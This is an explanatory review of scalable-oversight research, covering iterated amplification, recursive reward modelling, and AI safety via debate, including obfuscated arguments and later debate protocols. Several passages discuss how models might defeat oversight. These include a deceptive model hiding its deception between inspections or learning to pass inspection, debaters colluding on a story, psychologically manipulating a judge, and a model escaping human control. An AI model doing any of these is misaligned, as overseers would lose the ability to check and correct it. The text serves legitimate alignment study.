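OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, explained that the person must be able to recognise the smaller parts of a task and do very small pieces of it themselves. For example, someone defending a computer network might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. At the lowest level, a person decides whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

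Splitting a task among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argued that the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that a human team couldn't divide among people working at the same time. Christiano and colleagues compared the copies to employees without office politics, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite their politics, which is some evidence that copies working together can outperform one. The paper's experiments don't provide such evidence, because they used small algorithmic tasks and replaced the person with a program.

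Yudkowsky doubted that small pieces of thinking add up in this way. He imagined copies of an agent that exists for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, when no copy lasts long enough to understand it. The copies might do it by following a procedure, as clerks could carry out a computer program one step at a time. But the clerks' good intentions wouldn't affect the result, since none of them would know whether the program was doing good or harm. Yudkowsky argued that a system built from well-meaning parts isn't necessarily well-meaning, and that Christiano needed a further assumption to show that it would be.

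Christiano replied that systems go wrong when something inside them optimises for a result nobody wanted, not merely because their parts fail to see the whole. He planned to start with weak agents that don't optimise in this way, combine them so that they gain ability without starting to do so, and repeat. He conceded that if the copies themselves ran a harmful optimisation process, the plan would have made no progress on the problem. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks. His condition for safety is more plausible than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but he didn't address the harder part of the challenge, which was to explain how a tree could meet that condition while inventing something none of its members understood.

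### Do errors accumulate?

Even when people can split a question, small mistakes may spoil the answer. Suppose an answer needs 100 steps to be right, and each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 are right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If three copies of the model work on each step, make independent mistakes and take a majority vote, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 100 steps are right about 97% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, which a vote can't correct. Each round of training may also lose some accuracy, because the model imitates the team imperfectly and the next team relies on that model.

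Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn an overseer against the task, and that overseer could then pass the message to others. A bigger tree gives such a message more chances to reach an overseer. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed to prevent this by breaking messages into small pieces. Suppose a message must reach a certain complexity to corrupt one person. If the group breaks every message that complex into simpler, harmless pieces, only a more complex message can corrupt the group. A group made up of such groups should be even harder to attack. For this to work, researchers would have to find a suitable measure of complexity and show that people can break up every message above some level and stay safe from those below it.

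Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) showed how much limiting what an overseer sees changes the job. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for a task and reads as much as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 probably wouldn't. Saunders estimated that this range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. In principle, someone could record in advance the overseer's response to every input in such a set, then replace the overseer with a lookup table.

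According to Saunders, Wei Dai objected that an overseer restricted in this way loses much of ordinary human judgement. People have knowledge that they can't break into pieces and can use only when they see a whole task. Christiano acknowledged, for example, that such an overseer would translate a sentence less well if it saw only small parts at a time. The model would learn explicit rules for reasoning, which people would first have to work out, instead of learning to reason directly from people.

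Writing such rules is harder than it looks. Saunders gave the example of the question "What action does the user want me to take?" A natural approach is to ask first what the user's values are and then which action is best according to them. This produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong in ways that matter.

Christiano replied that explicit steps can recover more than one might expect, and illustrated this with a game about pictures. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One calls it a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports the claim about ears by describing two lines that meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Amplification could follow the same claims in reverse, from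 pixels up to the cat.

Three rounds are very little evidence, and pictures are a favourable case because they consist of pixels that a judge can check. It is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for a judgement about whether a company's managers are trustworthy. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood the low-bandwidth version. He still saw a use for high-bandwidth overseers on limited tasks and for a limited time, while researchers looked for something that would keep working as models improved.

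### Does the model keep the person's aims?

A team might give excellent answers and still train a model with a different aim. One commenter on Saunders's post distinguished between choosing a good target for training and producing a model that pursues it. The commenter compared training to evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes but produced humans, who want many other things. A model might likewise give the team's answers during training while pursuing a different aim, and behave differently later. The commenter thought amplification was a real step forward in choosing a target, but that failure to produce a model that pursues it was the most likely reason efforts to align AI would fail, with this method or most others based on machine learning.

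Yudkowsky was most interested in amplification because it might build on exact imitation of people. An exact imitation of a decent person would share that person's aims, whereas a system trained to win the person's approval might not. But he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming people. It is harder to build a Go program that a scholar can't distinguish from Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one that beats him. A system capable of such an imitation might already be dangerous. A rougher imitation could pass for human in every test and still do harm that people couldn't detect. Language models have since become very good at imitating human writing, so his argument about the difficulty of imitation is weaker than it looked in 2018. His concern about undetected harm is as strong as ever, because good imitation doesn't show what else a model has learned.

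Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either, and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted the stronger team to carry out informed oversight of each new model and to look for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. But the stronger team depends on earlier models being trustworthy. Christiano hoped to proceed in small steps, in which a trustworthy model would help form a slightly stronger team, and that team would make sure the next model was trustworthy too. He told Yudkowsky that he would largely give up hope for his approach if either informed oversight or reliable training proved impossible.

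Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could get an aligned, powerful AI from this scheme without already having an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but he couldn't see why Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also believed that other approaches faced many of the same difficulties.

### Recursive reward modelling

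In November 2018, a month after the amplification paper, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a similar method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The 2018 version of amplification trains the model to imitate the team's answers, whereas recursive reward modelling uses RLHF, with the assisted person as the rater. A first agent trains on the judgements of an unaided user. It then helps the user judge a second agent, which helps the user judge a third.

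The method relies on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. A user would need many hours to read each one, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. OpenAI later used a similar idea to train a model to summarise whole books.

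A model that learns by imitation is unlikely to do much better than its team. One that learns from reward can find ideas that nobody on the team would have had, but it can also learn to produce work that the team overrates, especially in respects that the assistants fail to check. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could point out what the list omits. They didn't know whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could be set up to correct them.

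*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later estimated how well chains of overseers might work and how many levels of oversight would give them the best chance of success. It measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. In its numerical examples, oversight of a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer succeeded less than 52% of the time, and the rate fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from a simplified model and don't measure amplification directly, but they are a good reason not to assume that adding levels will solve the problem.

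### How amplification compared with its rivals in 2020

By 2020 amplification had several variants. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared them with alternatives such as debate, and six of his eleven proposals were forms of amplification, counting recursive reward modelling. He was then at MIRI. He asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: would people be happy with a model that really pursued the objective used in training?
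- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues this objective and not some other?
- Training competitiveness: could a developer with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished model do the work that people want from advanced AI?

Hubinger gave no scores and didn't rank the proposals, but the differences he found between the main forms of amplification were large.

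| | Imitation | Approval | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learns to do | Copy the assisted person's answers | Win the assisted person's approval | Maximise a reward learned from the assisted person |
| What perfect training would lead to | HCH, a tree of people | A tree of people and approval-seeking models | A tree of people and reward-seeking models |
| Main attraction | People do all the reasoning | People can approve ideas they wouldn't have had | The model can learn long-term strategies |
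| Main concern | Some insights may not split into parts | Bad ideas may sound convincing | Models may compete to control the final answer |

Imitation did best on outer alignment, because it is easier to predict what a tree of people will do than what a tree containing unfamiliar models will do. But Hubinger noted that its safety depends on who the people are and how they behave, and that training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, time and model size. He expected imitation to be practical to train for mental work such as general decision-making, but not for skills such as fine motor control. Whether it would be capable enough depended on whether a tree of people could reproduce flashes of insight, a question close to one Yudkowsky and Christiano had debated two years earlier.

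Inner alignment was the least settled question for every form of amplification. Hubinger considered having the assisted person inspect the model from time to time, but a model that became deceptive between inspections might learn to hide the deception. The alternative was to make inspection part of training, to steer the model away from deception from the start, but the model could then learn to pass the inspection without being safe.

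Because deception is hard to detect directly, Hubinger suggested that inspectors check something simpler, namely whether a model chooses its answers by comparing them with a fixed standard, such as what HCH would say, or by predicting their effects. A model that doesn't consider the effects of its answers has no reason to deceive anyone. Inspectors would need good tools for reading networks to tell the two apart, and he thought a deceptive model might still escape detection by an overseer stronger than itself.

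## Debate and the argument from complexity theory

In amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions that would expose a bad answer. Debate gives this job to a second model, which is rewarded for showing a judge what is wrong with the first model's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), five months before the amplification paper appeared. They had come across the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

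Irving and colleagues started from the worry that a model's work could have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A second model could point these out, but it might also allege flaws that aren't there. The first model therefore needs a chance to answer, and the second may need to reply in turn. Irving and colleagues let the two models keep replying to each other until a human judge knows enough to decide.

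### The rules of the game

Papers on debate usually call the two models, or debaters, Alice and Bob. The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won. The instruction might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
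5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Suppose the question is whether a company can repay its debts. Alice says yes, Bob says no, and after a few exchanges they might disagree only about whether a certain customer has signed a contract. The judge can look at the contract without reading the accounts.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one network, which improves by playing against itself as AlphaGo Zero did. Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards, they can take the model's opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. They can also train a reward model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people judge only some of the debates.

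Unlike lawyers and competitive debaters, who often have to argue for an assigned side, Alice and Bob choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would give the opponent something to attack.

### A debate about a holiday

The paper's example is the question of where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, but nobody can tell from this answer alone whether there is a better destination. Bob then answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge now prefers Bali.

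If the judge could always rank two destinations correctly, the debate could stop there. Alice would have to open with the best destination, since Bob could beat any other by naming a better one. But this judge has forgotten about the traveller's passport. Alice points out that it won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali is ahead again. If Alice has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

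The judge might have felt sure after Bob's first move, and again after Alice's point about the passport. So the debate continues until one side gives up, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

The vacation debate leaves out many relevant points, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and Hawaii, which is warm and needs no passport for an American. The full case for Bali is a tree containing every such point, every reply to it, and every reply to those. If each statement had ten possible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million ways, and the judge reads only one of them. That one is informative because each debater chose the strongest move available at every turn, so Alice would have used a better reply to Bali than the passport if there had been one.

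For the same reason, a debater who changes the subject should lose. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. This rule would be harsh in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but the case for debate concerns fully trained debaters who already know their best arguments.

Irving and colleagues compared judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go as an amateur. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. The method depends on the players being good, and about equally good. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and the judge couldn't have known from the debate that this was a mistake.

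### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. For a question 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000 steps, while a program that needs 2^100 steps would never finish in practice.

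A judge working alone can answer only the questions in the class P, those it can solve in polynomial time. If a model supplies an answer and the judge only has to check it, the questions the judge can settle make up the class NP. For example, filling in a hard Sudoku of any size may take a very long search, but checking a completed grid is quick. In symbols, the judge can confirm that there exists an x for which H(q, x) is true, where q is the question and x is the model's answer.

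Debate adds an opponent, Bob, who answers Alice's move x with a reply y before H decides. Alice needs only one good move, so "there exists" describes her turn. That move has to survive every reply Bob could make, so "for all" describes his. Alice can win if there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) is true. In the holiday example, this means there is a destination the judge prefers to every alternative Bob could name. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the chain.

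| What the judge receives | What has to be true for "yes" to win | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | H(q) | P |
| One model's answer | There exists x: H(q, x) | NP |
| An answer and a reply | There exists x, for all y: H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | There exists x₀, for all x₁, there exists x₂, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. A standard theorem shows that any question in PSPACE can be written as one of these alternating chains, with a polynomial-time check at the end. Since a debate plays out such a chain, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

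Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. These add up to 26, so at least one count must be false, and her opponent, Bob, disputes the upper one. Alice splits that range in two, Bob again picks the half he says is miscounted, and after about seven splits they are arguing about one number. If it is 91, which Alice has counted as prime, the judge finds that it is 7 × 13 and Bob wins. For the primes up to 10^100, the debate would need only about 330 splits, although no computer could go through all those numbers.

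### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, which for the primes up to 10^100 would take an impossible amount of work. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The result does establish that, in principle, a weak judge needn't limit the quality of the answers that training rewards.

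Whether debate works with people depends on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theorem can't establish this, because a person may still believe the wrong side after a perfectly played debate. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting. In their first test, programs argued about handwritten digits and another program judged the debate, so it provided little evidence about people.

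### The reasons to worry in the original paper

Irving and colleagues gave a long list of ways debate could fail, many of which concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, whether or not the arguments are valid. A debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, finding out who judges well, training people to judge better, or at least learning which questions people can't judge reliably.

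Judges may also fail to understand the debate. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a proof is correct. The proof is thousands of pages long and in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow their disagreement to a single logical step. The judge may be able to check this step without knowing what its terms mean, much as anyone can see that if all forgetful functors are unique, then this forgetful functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

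Many judgements, including most about debt, require weighing several kinds of evidence, but a debate examines just one. Alice could summarise all the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces simply add up, but it isn't clear that it works otherwise.

Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. In those cases, the judge should reward a debater who admits not knowing and can defend that answer. But if the defence is too easy, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance an acceptable way for debate to fail, but thought a successful lie could be disastrous.

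Training raises other worries. Both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. Training models to be convincing also seems close to training them to deceive. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest is an obvious remedy, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so they could collude on a consistent story. A debater might also try to manipulate the judge psychologically. Short statements make this harder, and the opponent can win by pointing out the manipulation, but neither precaution helps if the first successful attempt puts the model beyond human control.

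### How debate compares with amplification

Complexity theory has two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. One uses games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate. The other uses recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller questions, as amplification does. Irving and colleagues therefore expected debate and amplification to be about equally powerful in theory.

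In practice, debate and amplification differ mainly in who asks the questions. In amplification, a person or a network that imitates one asks them, and may never think of the question that would expose a bad answer. In debate, an opponent as capable as the answerer is rewarded for finding that question.

This can make debates much shorter. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best of a thousand, because Bob does the searching. Amplification would have to compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds. The advantage disappears if developers also train amplification's questioner to expose the answerer's mistakes. Since developers can add features of either method to the other, the choice between them matters less than their shared assumption that somebody can find the flaw in a bad answer.

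### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious objection to debate is that sometimes nobody can find the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano raised it in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates about physics between people. They had already fixed several problems with the rules. For example, they let each side question a copy of the opponent saved at the time of a statement, to stop debaters from using ambiguous words and choosing the meaning later. But they had no fix for arguments with flaws nobody could find, which they called obfuscated arguments.

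Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to work. One is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but he can truthfully say only that each subclaim has a small chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If every subclaim rests on another 100 of the same kind, the chance of reaching the false one falls to 1 in 10,000.

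The judge can't simply reject arguments like this, because an honest argument can look the same. It may also have 100 steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong without being able to say which. Almost every step of the dishonest argument is right, so telling it apart from an honest one, where every step is right, takes roughly as many checks as there are steps.

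Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A quick test proves that it can be divided into smaller factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the subclaims that no factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. At least one of these is false. A debater who could always identify a false subclaim could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which no known method can do in practice for a number this large. The structure is the same as in the prime-counting debate, except that Bob no longer has unlimited computing power.

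A judge might see through this trick, since a proof that a test works looks nothing like an unsupported claim about factors. Physics arguments for right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater supports an answer with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains many false premises, but the debater doesn't know which they are. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

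Barnes and Christiano concluded that it had been "overly optimistic" to hope that debaters could show a huge argument to be sound by examining a few well-chosen parts of it. If the debaters' computing power is limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices. This is a very large drop from PSPACE, and it would matter in practice. An experienced lender may be right to distrust a set of accounts after seeing hundreds like it, but unable to write out an argument that a newcomer could check at every step. Barnes and Christiano thought experts were justifiably confident far more often than they could produce such an argument. They also expected the problem to affect amplification, where a flaw in the tree of subquestions can be just as hard to find.

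### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, given in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is a set of rules that leave nothing hidden and let the honest debater always win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. The rules also cover systems that behave partly at random. The 2018 method of repeated halving couldn't handle these systems, because a liar could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

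In return, the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This is practical for an argument with a few thousand steps. But if each claim rests on 100 others, and this continues for five levels, there are ten billion claims at the bottom, and debate was meant to avoid the work of writing them all out.

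### Prover-estimator debate

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a way to keep the debate short and still deal with obfuscation. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges one small claim directly. In earlier rounds, the rules compare Bob's probabilities for the subclaims with the one he gave for the claim they support. Alice gains if these are inconsistent and she predicted the direction of the error, and she gains more for larger errors.

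In the example with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, Bob can say that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. To gain much, Alice has to find a probability that is badly wrong. Only the false subclaim has one, and she doesn't know which subclaim that is either. If she picks a true subclaim and says Bob's 99% is too low, he is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. She therefore no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, as she did under the old rules.

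An honest Alice can have trouble refuting a dishonest Bob, though. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and gives the same 99% to each. Each estimate is again wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice can't gain much by correcting him, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. She therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of differing from the truth. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

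If a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% error on each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. But if the conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and 66 of 99 found that it works, ρ is only about 4. A liar would have to overturn 17 of the 66 to reverse the majority. This requires an average error of about 26 percentage points across the 66, which is easy to punish.

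Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can always come out ahead if her argument is stable and she knows the answers to her own subclaims. They also proved that a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average against a Bob who uses somewhat more computing power than she does, whether or not her argument is stable. When an argument is unstable, the risk is therefore that a true conclusion will be rejected, not that a false one will be accepted. The bound on Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so Alice would have to present 100 subclaims in several small stages.

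The main theorem in the original 2025 version contained an error, which came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the corrected version of July 2026.

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a comment on the announcement, she wrote that the new rules don't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. It had always been possible to reject every suspicious argument, but they had asked how to reject the dishonest ones and keep the honest ones that look the same. Irving agreed with her overall assessment, and it seems right. The rules protect a judge from obfuscated lies, but honest arguments that depend on every step still fail.

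Nobody knows how many true conclusions have a stable argument, though it matters a great deal. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a true conclusion has one whenever enough independent evidence supports the small claims at the bottom of the argument. But the judge needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent. For example, if three analysts who think a company is sound have all read the same report, they provide little more evidence than one.

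### How far such guarantees can reach

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplified the rules and showed their limits. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once if he can demonstrate this. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities determined by the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Bob therefore never has to know which subclaim is false.

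If Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim but most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these. If she says that 50 out of 99 support it, a single bad paper would reverse the result and Bob might have to check all 50, so he objects instead.

In general, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, and at least 1/ρ^d after d levels. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 debates would catch it with 99% probability. That requires a lot of human judgement for one question, but far less than checking all of the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 subclaims at each split.

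These rules cover the same problems as the prover-estimator version but give a stronger guarantee. They work for each question, not only on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier version Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using a person's answers but nothing about how the person reaches them. For the 100 subclaims that must all hold, any such procedure that gets the right answer at least 90% of the time needs at least 80 human judgements. A cleverer procedure of this kind therefore couldn't solve the problem that a single check has only a 1% chance of catching Alice.

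A better method would need something these rules don't use. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could write down the procedure behind human judgement in enough detail to exploit it, but they left open whether Bob's ability to solve problems could help. Barnes had suggested something similar in her comment. Debaters sometimes understand a subject well enough that they would quickly spot any flaw in an argument, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. If rules could identify these cases, a judge could trust a long and fragile argument when the opponent finds nothing wrong with it.

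### How much the judge has to read

Debate may also reduce the effort required of human judges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a measure called debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

The judge needs to read surprisingly few bits to check a long computation. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of about a million logic gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit label for the gate, then the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether the output is correct for those inputs. The judge reads 23 bits, and a circuit twice the size would require only one more.

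Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same trick to the judge's work by having Alice carry out the judge's computation and Bob point to an error in it. They proved that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra fixed information allowed for each input length. So the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that debate can decide efficiently in theory.

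The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it offers no protection against obfuscated arguments. It also measures the judge's work by the amount of reading, not its difficulty. A judge can check one logic gate quickly, but the last disputed point in a debate about a company might be whether its managers are honest, which is much harder to judge.

### From ideal debaters to people and models

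All these results assume that the person's answers at the end of a debate are correct. When a reader of the 2025 announcement asked what happens if people consistently rate unwelcome claims as improbable, Irving replied that such a bias can make the outcome unsafe even if the debate works perfectly. Debate is a quick way to find the conclusion that people would reach by judging every part of the argument, so if they would judge the parts badly, the conclusion will be bad. He hoped that better rules could tolerate some kinds of consistent error. He was particularly concerned about plans to use AI for safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

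The theorems about limited debaters also assume that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't answer. Using two copies of one model helps, and the 2018 paper suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations. This is the informed oversight problem again, with a model in place of the human overseer. It may be easier in this form, since a copy of Alice is better able than a person to interpret her activations, but nobody has proved that the copy would detect everything she does.

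The proofs also don't show that training will produce debaters who play well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that builds him, but the procedure needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what debate still needs before it could support an argument that a very capable system is safe: a guarantee that training explores enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even then, the paper's argument covers only settings where no single mistake is very harmful.

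Irving thought most experiments since 2018 had been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, which may be why few people had studied such arguments. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who study each question in depth. She would test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, which is much harder to show than a small improvement over judging without debate.

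## Experiments with a stand-in judge

Amplification and debate both depend on human judgements, which are slow to collect and hard to grade. In 2018, researchers tested both methods with a program in place of the person. Later researchers often used a language model weaker than the models it judged. With a stand-in, researchers can pick questions whose answers they already know, withhold the answers from the judge, and count how often it decides correctly. They can also control the size of the judge's disadvantage. The judge may be less capable than the debaters, or equally capable but unable to see something they can, such as the article a question is about. Irving and colleagues described the second arrangement as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

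A stand-in can show whether a procedure works with a judge that has a particular weakness, but not whether people have the same weakness or would respond to the procedure in the same way. Unlike a person, a program never gets bored or dislikes a debater. A language model may also be misled by tricks that would fool few people, such as a solution that states the judge's verdict in advance.

### Judging a digit from a few pixels

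In the 2018 debate experiment, two debaters each named a digit as the one shown in a small image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters had access to the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, started with none of it. The debaters then took turns revealing one pixel at a time from the written strokes, up to a total of four or six. The judge scored the two digits using only the revealed pixels, and the higher score won.

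Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it. They told one debater to argue for the true digit and the other to lie. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a well-trained debater should end up using it.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must keep its claim |
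|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last two columns show how often the honest debater won. It won much more often when the liar had to commit to one digit, especially with four pixels. A liar that doesn't have to commit wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out all nine. The vacation debate also required commitment, and Alice lost if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

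Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge easily mistook a 5 for an 8, for example, probably because much of a 5 fits inside an 8 and debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater could have refuted the lie by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow this. A debate can therefore fail because the honest side has no way to present its best evidence, even if the judge would have understood it.

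The experiment is good evidence that two opponents can choose more informative pixels than random selection would. It provides little evidence about training, because the debaters were search programs rather than trained models. Before each move, they tried out 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge as they did so. The liar also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can make things up.

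### Five puzzles for a scripted human

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles with exact answers. A short program took the human's place, splitting each question into subquestions and combining the model's answers. The last column shows how many times they called this program during training.

| Puzzle | Question | Calls to the scripted human |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many rounds of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
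| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | 20,000 |

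The shuffling puzzle shows how the splitting works. Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 rounds. The scripted human asks the model where item 5 is after six rounds, and the model answers position 40. The script then asks where an item at position 40 ends up after another six rounds, and the model answers position 9. Finally, the script looks up where one round moves an item at position 9. A question about six rounds splits into two about three rounds, and the script can answer each of those with three look-ups, without the model's help. The model therefore learns to handle two or three rounds first, then up to seven, then 15, 31 and 63.

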